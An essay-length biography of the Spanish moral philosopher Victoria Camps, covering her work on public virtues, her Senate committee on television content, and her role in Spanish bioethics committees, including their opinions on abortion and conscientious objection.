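# Victoria Camps: philosopher, senator and bioethicist

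## Philosophy studies, university career and first books, 1941 to 1993

Victoria Camps (Barcelona, 1941) is a Spanish moral philosopher. She began teaching at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) in 1972 and later held its chair of ethics. She also sat in the Spanish Senate, led bioethics committees in Catalonia and in Spain, and won the National Essay Prize in 2012. She has argued most often that a democracy needs both good laws and citizens with certain habits, which she calls public virtues.

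### Philosophy under the dictatorship

By her own account, Camps chose philosophy partly by chance. She told Pérez Bernal (2010), in *Filosofía y educación*, that few women went to university then and most of those who did enrolled in Filosofía y Letras, a degree that covered all the humanities. Her father had died early, so she worked in the office of a transport company while she studied. She spent her afternoons writing out delivery notes and invoices, and she told Lladó (2019), in *El compromiso ético es siempre subversivo*, that this gave her a practical view of things.

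The official philosophy of Franco's Spain was scholasticism, the medieval Catholic system that descends from Thomas Aquinas. In a 1996 lecture, which Casanovas (1997) published in *Les dimensions polítiques de la moral contemporània*, Camps said that its most modern thinker was Aquinas himself. Existentialism and Marxism circulated more or less clandestinely, but the universities did discuss English-language philosophy of language, because nobody in authority thought it very dangerous. This largely explains why Camps started with analytic philosophy, which tackles problems through logic and the study of language. She told Pérez Bernal that for her generation it was the "non-revolutionary" way of getting rid of scholasticism.

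Camps had some good teachers at the University of Barcelona. She praises José María Valverde and Francesc Gomà, and still remembers a class on Kant by Francesc Canals, whose thinking she calls very reactionary. Her worst teacher taught ethics, a subject with little standing at the time. In Madrid it shared a chair with sociology, which saved the state a salary and, Camps says, left room for the social doctrine of the Church.

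### From religion and language to ethics

As soon as she graduated, the Jesuit Alfonso Álvarez Bolado hired her as his assistant for almost no pay. She then married and spent a year in the United States, where she wrote her first book, *Los teólogos de la muerte de Dios* (1968), on the "death of God" theologians. She told Lladó that at the time she did not yet know what she wanted to work on. The book criticises theology to demystify it and open it to more readers. Nova Terra, a publisher in the progressive Christian circles she then frequented, published it.

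Her doctoral thesis, "La dimensión pragmática del lenguaje", turned to pragmatics, the study of what speakers do with words in a given situation. "It's cold in here" can report a temperature or ask someone to shut the window, and a listener cannot tell which from grammar alone. Camps maintained that no account of meaning can leave this dimension out. She drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein and on J. L. Austin, who had analysed promising and apologising as acts that people perform by speaking, and she argued against the linguist Noam Chomsky that language is above all a form of communication. Conventions govern such acts, but she thought it futile to look for a complete set of rules, since knowing how to use a rule is itself a practice. She showed a somewhat similar suspicion of codes in her later work on ethics. The thesis became the book *Pragmática del lenguaje y filosofía analítica* (1976), one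 of the first on the subject in Spanish.

Sources disagree about the doctorate. Pérez Bernal dates it to 1972, at the University of Barcelona. The author's note beside Camps (1995), *La formació d'opinió*, an article in the weekly *El Temps*, gives the same university but the year 1975. UOC's *Bioethics must, above all, be interdisciplinary* (2024), a profile from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, also gives 1975 but names the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). The later year is more likely, since the book followed in 1976 and she started teaching in 1972, a date easily confused with that of the degree. The note beside her own article is probably more reliable about the university than a press profile, but only the thesis record could settle the question.

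The UAB was new when she joined it, and its founders wanted professors and students to be closer than they were at older universities. She taught there from 1972, won a permanent post in 1979 and became full professor of ethics in 1986. From 1990 to 1993 she was vice-rector, and in June 1993 she entered the Senate.

Several influences drew her towards ethics in those years. She came to the subject through analytic philosophers, who had worked extensively on moral language, though she told Lladó, laughing, that analytic philosophy was very boring. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which asks what principles a fair society would adopt, had made moral and political questions respectable again. In Spain, the philosopher Javier Muguerza started a series of "ethics weeks", which Camps (2008) credits in *La impronta filosófica de Javier Muguerza* with first making ethics visible in philosophy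 departments.

Her first book on ethics was *La imaginación ética* (1983), an attack on moral theories about an abstract individual. Valcárcel, in *Sobre la imaginación ética de Victoria Camps*, takes its target to be an ethics that has lost its gods but still goes on "theologising", for instance by deriving its necessity from the pure structure of practical reason. *Ética, retórica, política* followed in 1988. Camps uses "rhetoric" to mean reasoning that aims to persuade particular people at a particular time, and she holds that moral argument is rhetoric in this sense, not a branch of logic. Vargas-Machuca (1991), in *La ironía edificante*, a review of her next book, was not convinced by its contrast between a democratic rhetoric and an aristocratic dialectic. He pointed out that people also look for good reasons together, and that persuasion that abandons reasons is not worth much.

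### Aranguren and Ferrater Mora

Camps considers herself the heir of José Luis López Aranguren and Josep Ferrater Mora, according to *Camps i Cervera, Victòria*, a profile on Interacció, a website of the Barcelona provincial council. When Lladó suggested to her that she was not their disciple, despite what people often say, she agreed, saying that they had influenced her but that she had not worked with them. In her 1996 lecture, she said that the professors who taught her most had never had her in a class, and named Aranguren, Ferrater Mora and the Marxist philosopher Manuel Sacristán.

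Aranguren held the chair of ethics and sociology in Madrid from 1955. The regime expelled him from the university in 1965, after he had headed a student march to hand the rector a list of demands, and Camps's teacher Valverde gave up his own chair in solidarity. As a student, Camps saw Aranguren only once, at a lecture, but she read his books as they came out. She took from him the view that lived morality matters more than the morality in treatises, and an interest in where ethics meets politics. He had given a seminar on that subject in 1963. In *La política como moral*, Camps finds in it the thesis that politics should give morality an institutional form, which she considers riskier than the usual worry about whether the two can be reconciled. By 1990 Spain had democratic institutions, and she was asking what sort of people they require. Unlike Aranguren, who would not tie himself to any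 power, even a democratic one, she went on to accept one public post after another.

Ferrater Mora's influence on Camps is harder to identify. She met him in the United States, and they wrote to each other and became friends, but when she speaks of him she does not name any doctrine she took from him.

### The argument of *Virtudes públicas*

Virtue ethics, an idea that comes from Aristotle, begins with the character and habits a person should form, whereas most modern moral theories begin with what a person ought to do and answer with a rule or a calculation of consequences. The Greek word for virtue, *areté*, means the excellence that allows something to fulfil its purpose well, as when a racehorse runs well or a lyre player plays well. Human beings also have excellences of this kind, which become second nature through practice.

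Camps prefers the old-fashioned word "virtues" to "values", which she thinks is primarily an economic term. She told Pérez Bernal that a value is something external that we may or may not decide to connect with our conduct, while a virtue is already part of the person and isn't adopted only when convenient.

Camps's *Virtudes públicas* grew out of lectures at the Juan March Foundation. It won the Espasa essay prize in 1990 and made her known outside the universities. She chose the word "public" in contrast to the Catholic morality of the dictatorship, which was private because it consisted almost entirely of precepts about the Church and sex. Its main virtues were faith and chastity. Spaniards had dropped it surprisingly quickly, and Camps asked what morality the citizens of a democracy needed in its place.

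Camps wants to keep the constitutions, declarations of rights and theories of justice that democracies already have. But she argues that although everyone shares the duty to uphold rights, in practice it falls to parliaments, governments and courts, so a person can agree with every article of the constitution without changing how they behave. In the prologue to a new edition of *Virtudes públicas*, Camps (2019) returns to this argument, using the equality of women as her example. Hardly anyone disputes the principle and the law supports it, yet men continue to abuse women. She concludes that the fault lies in attitudes, or what Aristotle called dispositions, and that adding more norms will not correct it.

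This inference is a little hasty, because abuse that continues under good laws might also mean that police and courts enforce them badly, and her example does not separate the two explanations. It does show that nearly complete agreement on a principle can leave people's behaviour unchanged, which is the point her argument depends on.

People acquire dispositions through practice and example. These virtues are therefore also "public" in another sense, because they prepare people for life with others and spread only when parents, teachers, politicians and journalists show them in their own conduct. But Camps writes that it is legitimate to talk of educating people's feelings only once it is clear that justice comes first and that its basic principles concern the redistribution of wealth.

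Camps is warier of solidarity than of the other two main virtues. In *Virtudes públicas*, the summary of her March lectures, she calls it "suspect" because people so easily take it for charity. In Vargas-Machuca's account of her argument, solidarity makes up for what justice misses, because general rules distribute goods by category, and some people fall between the categories or have nobody to speak for them.

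Suppose an old man lives alone on the fourth floor and the lift breaks down for a fortnight. He has a pension and a right to health care, and the owners have a maintenance contract. Nobody has violated his rights, but he cannot get his shopping upstairs, and because he does not complain, no official knows. A neighbour who habitually notices such things brings him some bread. She may also tell the social services, who had missed his need. No by-law could have made her notice. In 2010 Camps contrasted the donations that pour in after a disaster such as the earthquake in Haiti with the help people give each other close to home, which is more necessary but makes poor television. Her condition about justice also applies here. If the council uses the neighbour's kindness as an excuse for having no home-help service, solidarity has become the charity Camps distrusts.

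For Camps, having freedom means having responsibility. In her view, people who want to accuse others of allowing an injustice should first ask what they themselves are doing to prevent it. Max Weber had contrasted an ethics of principle with an ethics of responsibility for results. Camps refuses to choose between them, since she finds it as immoral to act without principles as to ignore the consequences of acting on them.

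Tolerance starts from respect for other people and their preferences, and from the belief that nobody has the whole truth, but it does not mean accepting everything. In an article from the same year, Camps (1990) lists practices, such as slavery and infanticide, that no culture may defend as its own way of living, and says that anyone who denies this has not understood the word "justice".

### The neutral state and the close community

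A liberal will object that a state should not teach virtue, because citizens disagree about how to live and a government that forms their character takes sides. Camps knows this argument well, and in *La construcció d'una ciutadania republicana* she attributes to Kant the view that it is too much to expect good intentions to keep the peace, and that legal limits on freedom are the only solid guarantee of it.

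Camps replied to Pérez Bernal that providing citizens with a morality is not, in principle, one of the liberal state's duties. Yet liberal societies have all felt an urgent need for civic education, she said, perhaps because they have noticed that citizens do not educate themselves. She added that justice and human rights bind everyone, while in personal morality each of us may choose a higher or lower standard. The virtues on her list belong to public morality, and some are very modest, such as keeping the streets clean and not making too much noise. She does not want to forbid everything she thinks wrong. Asked about the burqa, she said it was better not to ban it, but that the opposite view might also have an ethical basis.

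This answers the charge that she wants the state to prescribe a way of life. It is less helpful when people disagree about where to draw the line, as soon happens when a school teaches equality between the sexes to children from very traditional families.

Alasdair MacIntyre, the Scottish philosopher who wrote *After Virtue*, objects from the opposite position. He holds that to call a quality a virtue one must know what human life is for. The Greeks found a shared answer in the good of the city, and medieval Christians found one in God's authority. Modern individualists have no shared answer, so when they speak of virtues they use words that have lost their meaning. Only a community whose members share a conception of the good could restore the virtues.

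Camps told Pérez Bernal that communitarians are right that liberal principles are too abstract to motivate anyone and that liberals have neglected moral formation. But she calls MacIntyre an extreme case because his remedy gives up the universality of rights in favour of small communities on a religious model. She also suspects that the harmony of the Greek city was never quite real, though the Greeks could at least think of it as an ideal.

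Camps gives a better answer in her 1990 introduction, although she does not address it to MacIntyre there. She writes that we may not know for certain where we ought to be going, but we do know what we dislike and what nobody should have to put up with. If she is right, citizens do not need to agree on the purpose of human life to agree that a neighbour should not sit hungry behind his door. MacIntyre could still say that this agreement is shallow and will break under strain. Camps would probably not deny it, since she calls ethics a lesser evil, a way of patching a world that cannot be perfect.

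Vargas-Machuca welcomed the book but had two serious criticisms. The first concerned Camps's chapter on "the genius of women", which argues that women's separate history has given them attitudes that favour an ethics of virtue. He sided with the feminist philosophers Celia Amorós and Amelia Valcárcel, who had warned that a right to be different can give an excuse to people who would prefer women's equality to come slowly. He also objected that the book did not discuss economics or the actual dilemmas of democratic politics, and he thought good reasons and good habits have little effect where power and interests decide.

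### *Paradojas del individualismo*

*Paradojas del individualismo* (1993) examines the free modern individual, who had caused the trouble in both disputes. Camps told Pérez Bernal that putting the individual at the centre was an advance, and that human rights rest on it because they are rights of persons. But it also encouraged people to understand freedom in a purely negative way, as being free to do whatever the law does not forbid. If freedom means only that, people who keep the law have nothing further to ask about how to use it.

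Camps wants people to ask what to do with the freedom the law leaves them. They can devote all of it to their own affairs or use some of it to cooperate with others, and in her view only someone capable of choosing between the two fully determines his or her own life. That capacity is a matter of character, which laws cannot supply. She therefore includes the virtues in liberalism, because people need them to use the liberty they already have.

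## Senator and broadcasting regulator, 1993 to 2008

### An independent in the Socialist group

Camps entered the Senate, the upper house of the Spanish parliament, after the general election of 6 June 1993. Though not a party member, she sat for the Socialists' Party of Catalonia (PSC), the ally of the governing Socialist party (PSOE). Voters elect most senators directly, by province, and regional parliaments appoint the rest. Interacció connects her seat with the 1993 election, so voters probably elected her. Her term ended in early 1996, when the government dissolved parliament ahead of schedule. In *El Senado*, a chronicle of the chamber's work in 1995, Dorrego de Carlos writes that people had expected an early dissolution since October 1995, when the lower house rejected the budget.

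The constitution forbids binding mandates, so a party cannot legally tell any senator, whether a member or an independent, how to vote, or take back the seat. An independent is also outside the party's discipline, but has no say in choosing its leaders and needs its goodwill to stand again. In the chamber, independents differed little from party members because senators speak mostly through their parliamentary groups. In the Cortes Generales' *Diario de Sesiones del Senado* (1993), the official record of debates, Camps speaks for the Socialists and says "we". She could still put awkward questions to a Socialist government. A Cortes Generales agenda from May 1995 lists her question about why a national commission did not yet exist.

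### The committee on television content

The government had licensed three private television channels in 1989. People who hoped that competition would improve programmes were soon disappointed, and by 1993 Spaniards had a word, *telebasura* ("trash TV"), for shows that exploited scandal and other people's misfortunes. That April the Ministry of Education persuaded the broadcasters to sign a code of ethics. Officials thought that a signed promise ought to be enough in a country with freedom of expression, according to Núñez Ladevéze's *Ética de los contenidos televisivos y mecanismos para su análisis* (1998).

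In November Pedro Agramunt, a senator of the conservative Popular Party, told the chamber that viewers' associations were constantly reporting breaches and that prosecutors and judges had intervened over some programmes. He also cited the Spanish Paediatric Association, which had calculated that a child could see 18 kidnappings, more than 100 murders and 878 fights in a week of television. These figures cover what was broadcast and do not show what an ordinary child watched or how it affected the child.

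Nearly all the parliamentary groups signed the request for a special committee, and Alberto Ruiz-Gallardón of the Popular Party signed first. The Senate approved the committee without a vote on 17 November 1993 and gave it twelve months to report. Camps became its chair. *Belén Esteban en el Senado* (Martí Sánchez, 2012), a study of how Spanish politicians have talked about trash TV, dates the committee to December, perhaps because its members first met then.

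In her speech in that debate, the first in which she defended a motion, Camps made two complaints that needed different remedies. According to the Cortes Generales, she said that reality shows about rapes, kidnappings and missing teenagers easily violated constitutional rights to privacy, dignity and the protection of children, and she wanted them controlled and limited. She also complained that much of the remaining schedule was simply bad, citing feeble quiz shows, unbearable films and incredible soap operas. Bad programmes did not violate constitutional rights, so she looked to public television for better ones. It had copied the private channels when it should have been making programmes they had no commercial reason to make. Her best example was pensioners, who watched more television than any other age group. Nobody made programmes for them because they bought little and so were of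 no use to advertisers.

Broadcasters usually answer such complaints by saying that they give people what they want. Camps replied that demand depends on supply and that viewers had little else to choose from. She finished by quoting verses about a public that eats straw when given straw and grain when given grain. She attributed them to Lope de Vega, but they are by Tomás de Iriarte, an eighteenth-century writer of fables, who was attacking authors who made the same excuse. Núñez Ladevéze similarly compares watching free television to finding seven bottles of milk in the refrigerator every day, instead of filling it ourselves, and feeling free because we can pick one. Neither comparison proves that viewers would have chosen better programmes, but high ratings do not prove that they preferred what they watched if they had little else to choose from.

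### What the committee proposed, and what became of it

The committee heard journalists, advertisers, television executives, academics, lawyers, viewers' associations and politicians. Martí Sánchez found that representatives of social organisations at the April 1994 hearings agreed that trash TV was harming children and degrading society, but did not specify which content they meant, which is a serious gap if a public body is to act against it.

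The committee asked Núñez Ladevéze and Pedro Oriol Costa, a professor at Camps's university, to write its basic report. Núñez Ladevéze is therefore not a neutral source, but he quotes the conclusions directly. The committee called television programmes both a commodity and "a cultural good" that deserves protection, and observed that nobody checked their quality the way people check other consumer products. It thought legal control would work only if television professionals personally believed it was right and had public support. Codes of ethics could complement the law. The committee also found that citizens had few ways to make themselves heard.

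Describing programmes as both cultural works and products matters to the argument. Núñez Ladevéze explains that if they were only cultural works, any quality control would look like censorship, whereas society already accepts minimum standards for products. But the standard he has in mind is moral, and it is harder for a committee to judge the morality of a programme than to inspect an ordinary product.

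The main recommendation was a Higher Council for Audiovisual Media, an independent authority for the whole country. In 1995 every party in the Senate except United Left, which abstained at the last minute, voted for a legislative proposal to create it. The parliamentary term ended before the proposal became law, and the agreement between the parties collapsed soon afterwards. After the Popular Party came to power in 1996, the government department responsible for information took up the proposal. Somebody leaked an unfinished draft, which critics called a "gag law". The opposition joined the criticism, and the department dropped the project.

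In October 1997 the Catalan nationalists of Convergència i Unió, who were supporting the government, presented a similar bill in the Senate. The Popular Party, whose own senator had been the first to sign for the committee in 1993, used its absolute majority to reject the bill and offered instead a small committee on content inside the telecommunications regulator. Núñez Ladevéze objected that this regulator depended on a ministry, had only economic powers and had members chosen for their expertise in other fields. In November the lower house unanimously asked the government to ensure that channels respected European rules and their own codes, including the 1993 code. Parliament legislated for a state audiovisual council in 2010, but no government appointed its members, and in 2013 the new markets and competition authority took over its functions.

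The committee's principal recommendation never took effect nationally. In July 1994, while the committee was at work, Spain adopted European rules protecting minors from harmful programmes, but a 1989 directive already required it to do so. In July 1996, a law in Catalonia created the Audiovisual Council of Catalonia, the nearest thing to the council that Camps's committee wanted.

### The Catalan council and the limits of self-regulation

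Camps sat on that council from 2002 to 2008, according to *Victòria Camps*, the biography on the website of the Fundació Grífols, the bioethics foundation she presides over. A Catalan law of 2000 had made the council an independent authority that could penalise broadcasters, and a 2005 law also let it grant licences.

Her own work at the council is harder to identify. In 2003 the council published a discussion paper on trash TV, and that December it held a conference on the subject. Martí Sánchez groups the paper with others that treat trash TV as an abuse of existing formats rather than a genre. That view is sensible, since a talk show about family quarrels can be decent or cruel. The subject was one of Camps's own interests, but the paper came from the whole council and there is no good reason to credit her with it.

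Camps prefers self-regulation, by which she means the limits that people or professions set themselves where the law sets none. She never proposed it as a substitute for law, so her place on a body with power to punish need not contradict that preference. In 1993 she told the Senate that the existing ethical codes were rudimentary and had achieved very little. In 2010 she was still urging professions to think about the virtues proper to their work, and complained to Pérez Bernal that they usually understand excellence as technical and forget that it can also be moral. She gave journalism as one example.

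A law can forbid a channel to identify a child, for instance, but it can hardly specify when a presenter should stop questioning the mother of a missing girl. A regulator watches the recording after the interview is over, so only the presenter or a decent producer can end it in time. Camps's case for professional virtue is strong here.

It is much weaker where decency costs money. Suppose two channels each have two million viewers at ten in the evening, and both show reconstructions of real crimes. If one switches to a documentary and half a million viewers go over to its rival, it loses money and has mostly just moved the audience for crime to the other channel. Each channel might prefer that both stopped, but neither has a reason to stop first.

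Events in Spain fit this objection well. The 1993 code failed within months, and Núñez Ladevéze reports that the worst sensationalism came in 1996 and 1997, when channels were still bound by the code they had signed. Broadcasters later adopted another code to protect children. In its *Informe sobre el cumplimiento del codigo de autorregulacion de contenidos televisivos* (2005), the monitoring group OCTA recorded that channels were keeping unsuitable programmes on air and leaving unsuitable content without an age rating.

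Broadcasters seem to need outside pressure to show restraint. In 1993 Agramunt wrote that Italian advertising agencies had begun advising clients not to buy time around such programmes, because the programmes put consumers off. The Spanish public broadcaster took *Perdóname*, a show about people's feelings, off the air after three weeks. Martí Sánchez records that a deputy had attacked it in parliament and that the broadcaster's director admitted it had been "incorrect". Private channels did not have to answer to deputies, which gives some support to Camps's view that public television should behave differently.

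When a regulator can impose real penalties, a channel that drops a crime show no longer loses viewers to one that keeps it. The Senate committee was probably too pessimistic in thinking that legal control works only when professionals believe in it, because fines also restrain people who think the rule is silly. The better argument against relying on fines is that somebody must decide what deserves one, and politicians are not always trustworthy judges. Martí Sánchez examined 124 parliamentary documents from 1993 to 2011 and concluded that parties had used the term *telebasura* largely to discredit whoever was running public television at the time.

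### Politics after the Senate

In 1996, the year she left the Senate, Camps published *El malestar de la vida pública* ("The malaise of public life"). The last years of the Socialist government had been full of corruption scandals, but the malaise she described to Pérez Bernal in 2010 has less to do with dishonest individuals than with the party system and the media, which she said had "colonised" politics. Parties need attention and the media look for scandal, so each encourages the other to turn public debate into a show. Politicians get carried along, and agreement on matters of general interest becomes almost impossible.

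The history of her own committee partly supports this. Nearly all the parties had agreed on a council, but the agreement collapsed once the phrase "gag law" could attract headlines and parties could gain by opposing it. But some of those who feared the draft were sincere. Journalists have good reasons to be nervous when a government drafts rules about content, even if they also have an interest in the result. Camps's diagnosis leaves little room for honest disagreement about what the common interest is.

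Camps told Pérez Bernal that nobody in politics can be sure of having made the best moral choice, so a good politician admits mistakes and corrects them, by changing a law if necessary. In her view, a politician must still keep to the basic principles in the constitution and be truly willing to deliberate with society. Within those limits, she applied Max Weber's distinction between principles and consequences to political office. She accepted that some moral compromise may be unavoidable, because consequences may oblige a politician to qualify a principle, but never to abandon it altogether.

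Her examples of what cannot be fully transparent are state secrets and reserved funds, which a government may spend without publishing their purpose. Reserved funds are an uncomfortable example because Spanish courts later convicted former Interior Ministry officials of embezzling them under the Socialist governments of the 1980s and 1990s. Camps would obviously condemn that, since stealing is not a qualified form of any principle. But secrecy hides the difference between a painful compromise and a theft, and her rule works only if somebody outside the government can see which it was.

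### Women and education

*El siglo de las mujeres* (1998) is about the equality of women, a subject on which Camps had drawn criticism for an earlier chapter about "the genius of women". She expects the twenty-first century to be the century of women because nobody can now stop the movement that won them education, work and legal rights. The remaining changes are harder to legislate, since men have to share the care of children and the home, and public life has to change so that women can take part without simply copying men. She told Pérez Bernal that in her youth women could in theory become doctors or engineers, but they had no role models and the idea often did not occur to them.

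In *Creer en la educación* (2008), Camps returns to the virtues and asks who should teach them. She argues that children need to learn respect, effort and a reasonable use of freedom in addition to their school subjects, and that schools cannot teach these alone if families and the rest of society teach the opposite. She had already told the Senate in 1993 that television educates people, well or badly, whether or not its owners intend it to.

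By 2010 Camps thought the main obstacle to an ethical life was an economy built on production for consumption. People do not learn to be fair or to cooperate from such an economy alone. She told Pérez Bernal that education should help people not to be dazzled by it and not to mistake wealth or success for happiness. She had little hope that the financial crisis would change this model, and saw no alternative to educating people. This was a milder remedy than she had wanted for television, where she had asked the public authorities to intervene because the market would not protect the people who most needed protection.

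## Bioethics: the Grífols Foundation and the public committees, from 1998

After she left the Senate in 1996, Camps took up bioethics, the study of the moral questions that medicine, health care and the life sciences raise. She wrote two books on it. Pérez Bernal dates *Una vida de calidad* ("A life of quality") to 2002 and describes it as a return to the virtues, this time in medical practice. *La voluntad de vivir* ("The will to live") followed in 2005, with the subtitle *Las preguntas de la bioética* ("The questions of bioethics"). The subtitle fits her view that ethics is better at raising questions than at settling them. She also spent years on public committees that had to settle some of these questions.

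### The Grífols Foundation

Grifols, a Barcelona company that makes medicines from blood plasma, created the Víctor Grífols i Lucas Foundation in 1998 and named it after a former head of the firm. According to its *Mission and objectives*, the foundation aims to promote bioethics through dialogue between specialists. It gives research grants and prizes, runs seminars and conferences, and publishes its own work and other texts on the subject. Unlike a public committee, it has no duty to advise anyone on a case or a law.

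Camps has been president of the Víctor Grífols i Lucas Foundation for most of its history. UOC lists the post with the year 1998, which may only be the year the foundation began, but she certainly held it by 2009. She still held it in June 2025, according to the foundation's *Victòria Camps and Núria Terribas Among the Most Influential Women in Catalonia* (2025), a notice about a Forbes list that included her and the foundation's director. The foundation's website still listed her as president that December.

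The link with the company is a reason for caution. Grifols collects much of its plasma from paid donors in the United States, and bioethicists disagree about whether anyone should pay for plasma. A foundation can be useful to a company simply by focusing on other subjects. But the Víctor Grífols i Lucas Foundation's *Welcome to the new members of the Board of Trustees* introduces a professor of criminal law and two doctors, Antoni Sitges-Serra and Víctor Montori, who have both written books attacking the influence of commercial interests on medicine. They would be odd choices for a board meant to flatter its founder, but their presence cannot show how the foundation would treat a grant proposal on paid plasma.

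### Hospital committees and national committees

Doctors, nurses or relatives bring a patient's case to a hospital ethics committee when they disagree or do not know what they ought to do. Its members, who usually include a lawyer and someone from outside the hospital, give advice that the doctor and the patient are free to ignore. They also write protocols for recurring situations. A national committee advises governments and parliaments, without meeting patients, on what the law should allow, so it has to consider every hospital.

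Camps sat on the ethics committees of two large Barcelona hospitals, Hospital del Mar and Vall d'Hebron, but these seats are hard to date. Neither appears in the short biography of her in the Spanish Bioethics Committee's first annual report, *Memoria anual de actividades 2009* (2009).

That biography calls her a member of the Catalan committee, while UOC says she headed it. But Marc Antoni Broggi was its president in November 2009, when the two committees met in Barcelona, and the Comité de Bioética de España's *Memoria anual de actividades 2011* (2011) also calls her only a member. She may have led it at some other time, but if she had done so before 2009, a biography that includes her years in the Senate would probably have mentioned it.

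### What a doctor can do with doubts

Camps told Pérez Bernal that the hardest thing in applied ethics is to convince scientists that ethics does not necessarily bring answers. It mostly adds to the doubts of people who have a decision to make. They still have to decide, and she thinks the job of ethics is to make sure they argue the decision well. She later wrote a book about doubt, *Elogio de la duda*.

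The doubts arise because principles clash. In a 2024 interview with UOC, mostly about AI in health care, Camps gave the example of how difficult it is to balance a patient's autonomy against the wish to help. She concluded that decisions should come out of deliberation among people from different disciplines, since no single profession is likely to notice everything that matters.

Suppose a woman of 78 has gangrene in one foot. Her surgeon is sure she will die within weeks unless he amputates, but she refuses, and he takes the case to the hospital's committee. On Camps's view, no ranking of principles settles whether her autonomy or her life comes first. The members can ask the surgeon whether she knows that she might walk again with a prosthesis, and whether she is in too much pain to think. A nurse may have heard her say that she dreads being a burden to her daughter, which she never told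 the surgeon. A psychiatrist can judge whether she is able to make the decision, and the philosopher may point out that the surgeon has been treating her refusal as proof that she isn't.

Somebody can look into each of these doubts by tomorrow. If the daughter says she would gladly take her mother in, the patient may agree to the operation. If the patient understands everything and still refuses, Spanish law gives her that right. The surgeon may think her decision is terrible, but he will know it is her own, and his task is then to keep her comfortable.

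Clinicians can fairly complain that deliberation takes time. When a bleeding patient refuses a transfusion at three in the morning, the doctor on duty needs a rule and can't wait for a committee to meet. Deliberation helps only if the committee has already done it and written down the result. Hospital protocols exist for this reason, so a committee needs to produce guidance as well as raise doubts.

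Camps is less convincing when she says that opposite options can be equally ethical, depending on how people argue for them. A surgeon who amputated against an informed refusal would be wrong however well he argued. She could reply that bioethics works within declarations of rights and principles that set limits, as she also told UOC. But then those limits partly determine which options are ethical, and at least one ethical question has an answer.

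### The Spanish Bioethics Committee

Spain created its national bioethics committee in 2007 through a law on biomedical research (BOE, 2007). The committee is independent and purely advisory, and has at most twelve members from science, law and bioethics. The regional governments jointly propose six, and the central government proposes the other six, three of them through the health ministry. The health minister appoints all the members and picks the president from among them. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and may not sit in a government or a parliament.

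The newspaper article *Un grupo diverso para una decisión casi unánime* (E. de B., 2009) listed who had proposed each of the first members. The education ministry had proposed Camps. Her colleagues included a Supreme Court judge, a paediatrician and a former Socialist deputy who had written the law on assisted reproduction.

The government appointed the committee's members in December 2007, but they did not meet until 22 October 2008. By then a new science ministry had taken over the committee, and its minister had named Camps president. The members unanimously confirmed her on 15 December. Her term ended with an order of 19 December 2012, published the following month as BOE's *Orden SSI/2890/2012, de 19 de diciembre* (2013).

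The committee started slowly. In her preface to its first annual report, Camps complained that the move between ministries had taken up months, and that a draft science law would have put the committee under a planned research ethics body and taken away most of its powers. The final 2011 law divided the work between the two bodies. She also wrote that no public institution facing a debate in bioethics had yet consulted the committee. Its members therefore chose their own subjects, starting with the most divisive.

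### The 2009 opinion on abortion

Since 1985 Spanish law had allowed abortion only on certain grounds, such as a serious risk to the woman's health, which a doctor had to certify. In 2009 the Socialist government proposed to let women decide for themselves in the first fourteen weeks. The committee discussed the proposal from June and approved its opinion on 7 October, after what its annual report calls an intense debate.

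In its press statement, the Comité de Bioética de España (2009) started from the premise that abortion pleases nobody and that the ultimate aim should be to reduce the conditions that lead women to it. It wanted better sex education and real help for women struggling to continue a pregnancy. But it found that the 1985 law had not worked satisfactorily and had left the final decision to third parties. It therefore supported a time limit of twelve weeks of embryonic development, or fourteen weeks of pregnancy as doctors usually count it. The members held that the ethical and legal value of the foetus is qualitatively different before and after that point. A fixed limit would protect the woman's freedom while still giving prenatal life some protection.

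They also considered girls of sixteen and seventeen. They thought it would be incoherent to recognise that a girl could decide and then deny her confidentiality, so they asked only that doctors routinely recommend telling her parents. Parliament's law of March 2010 was stricter, requiring her to inform at least one parent unless this would cause a serious conflict.

The microbiologist César Nombela cast the only dissenting vote, refusing to regard abortion as a right or as morally acceptable. His disagreement exposes the weakest step in the majority's reasoning, the claim that the foetus's value changes at the twelfth week. Embryologists can describe what has developed by then, but their findings don't determine how much that development matters morally. Someone who believes, as Nombela did, that human life has its full value from conception will not find any week more significant than another.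 The majority had good practical reasons for a limit somewhere, but the claim about the foetus's value needed more argument than the statement gives.

The statement also warned that the opinion did not reflect any particular member's view, so it is not a reliable guide to Camps's own view of abortion.

### The 2011 opinion on conscientious objection

Camps's contribution is easier to identify in the next opinion, on conscientious objection. Under the committee's work plan, she and the legal philosopher María Casado were its two rapporteurs, and in November 2010 she presented the subject to the Portuguese national committee in Lisbon. In her slides for that meeting, *La objeción de conciencia del personal sanitario* (Camps Cervera, 2010), she described objection as an aspect of freedom of thought, and added that individual freedoms are not the only right in a democratic society.

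The new abortion law let health workers refuse to take part, provided women could still get the service. The Comité de Bioética de España asked whether Spain should regulate such refusals throughout health care, and how. Its *La objeción de conciencia en sanidad* (2011) defined conscientious objection as refusing an act that the law requires, to avoid serious harm to one's own conscience. The Spanish constitution names only one kind, objection to military service, and the Constitutional Court had been inconsistent about the rest. In 1985 it held that doctors could object to abortion even if no law said so. Two years later it held that a general right to object would be the negation of the state.

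The members saw that in a hospital, both the doctor who refuses and the patient who asks for something the law guarantees her appeal to autonomy. They also noted that the comparison with military service was awkward, because the state forced young men into the army but nobody has to become a gynaecologist. They left that problem open and argued that regulation was necessary in any case, because without it nobody could say in advance which refusals were legitimate. If every rule were open to objection, people would obey the law only when they agreed with it.

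The committee therefore set limits on conscientious objection. Only individuals can object, not hospitals. The objection must concern a specific act, and it does not cover the care a patient needs afterwards if something goes wrong. Hospitals should know who their objectors are so they can organise the work. A doctor may change his mind, but he should not object in a public hospital and then perform the same procedure in a private clinic. The patient must always get the service. The committee also ruled out some cases. A doctor who wants to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's will has a moral dilemma, but he cannot call it conscientious objection. The same would apply to a surgeon who wants to amputate against the patient's will.

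The opinion passed by a majority on 13 September 2011, but half of the twelve members recorded reservations. Yolanda Gómez, a constitutional lawyer, voted for it but objected to a passage that seemed to let teachers refuse to train health workers in certain procedures. She thought any such right should be narrow and never extend to teaching theory. Four colleagues joined her, including Casado, the other rapporteur. Casado added a sharper complaint that the text protected the exception better than the rule and should have openly supported the professionals who do carry out abortions.

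Nombela voted against it for nearly the opposite reason. He argued that a doctor who believes abortion kills a human being is protecting someone else's life, so it is a mistake to treat his refusal as a private interest that competes with the public good. He also argued that the doctor's right to refuse should not depend on someone else being willing to perform the abortion.

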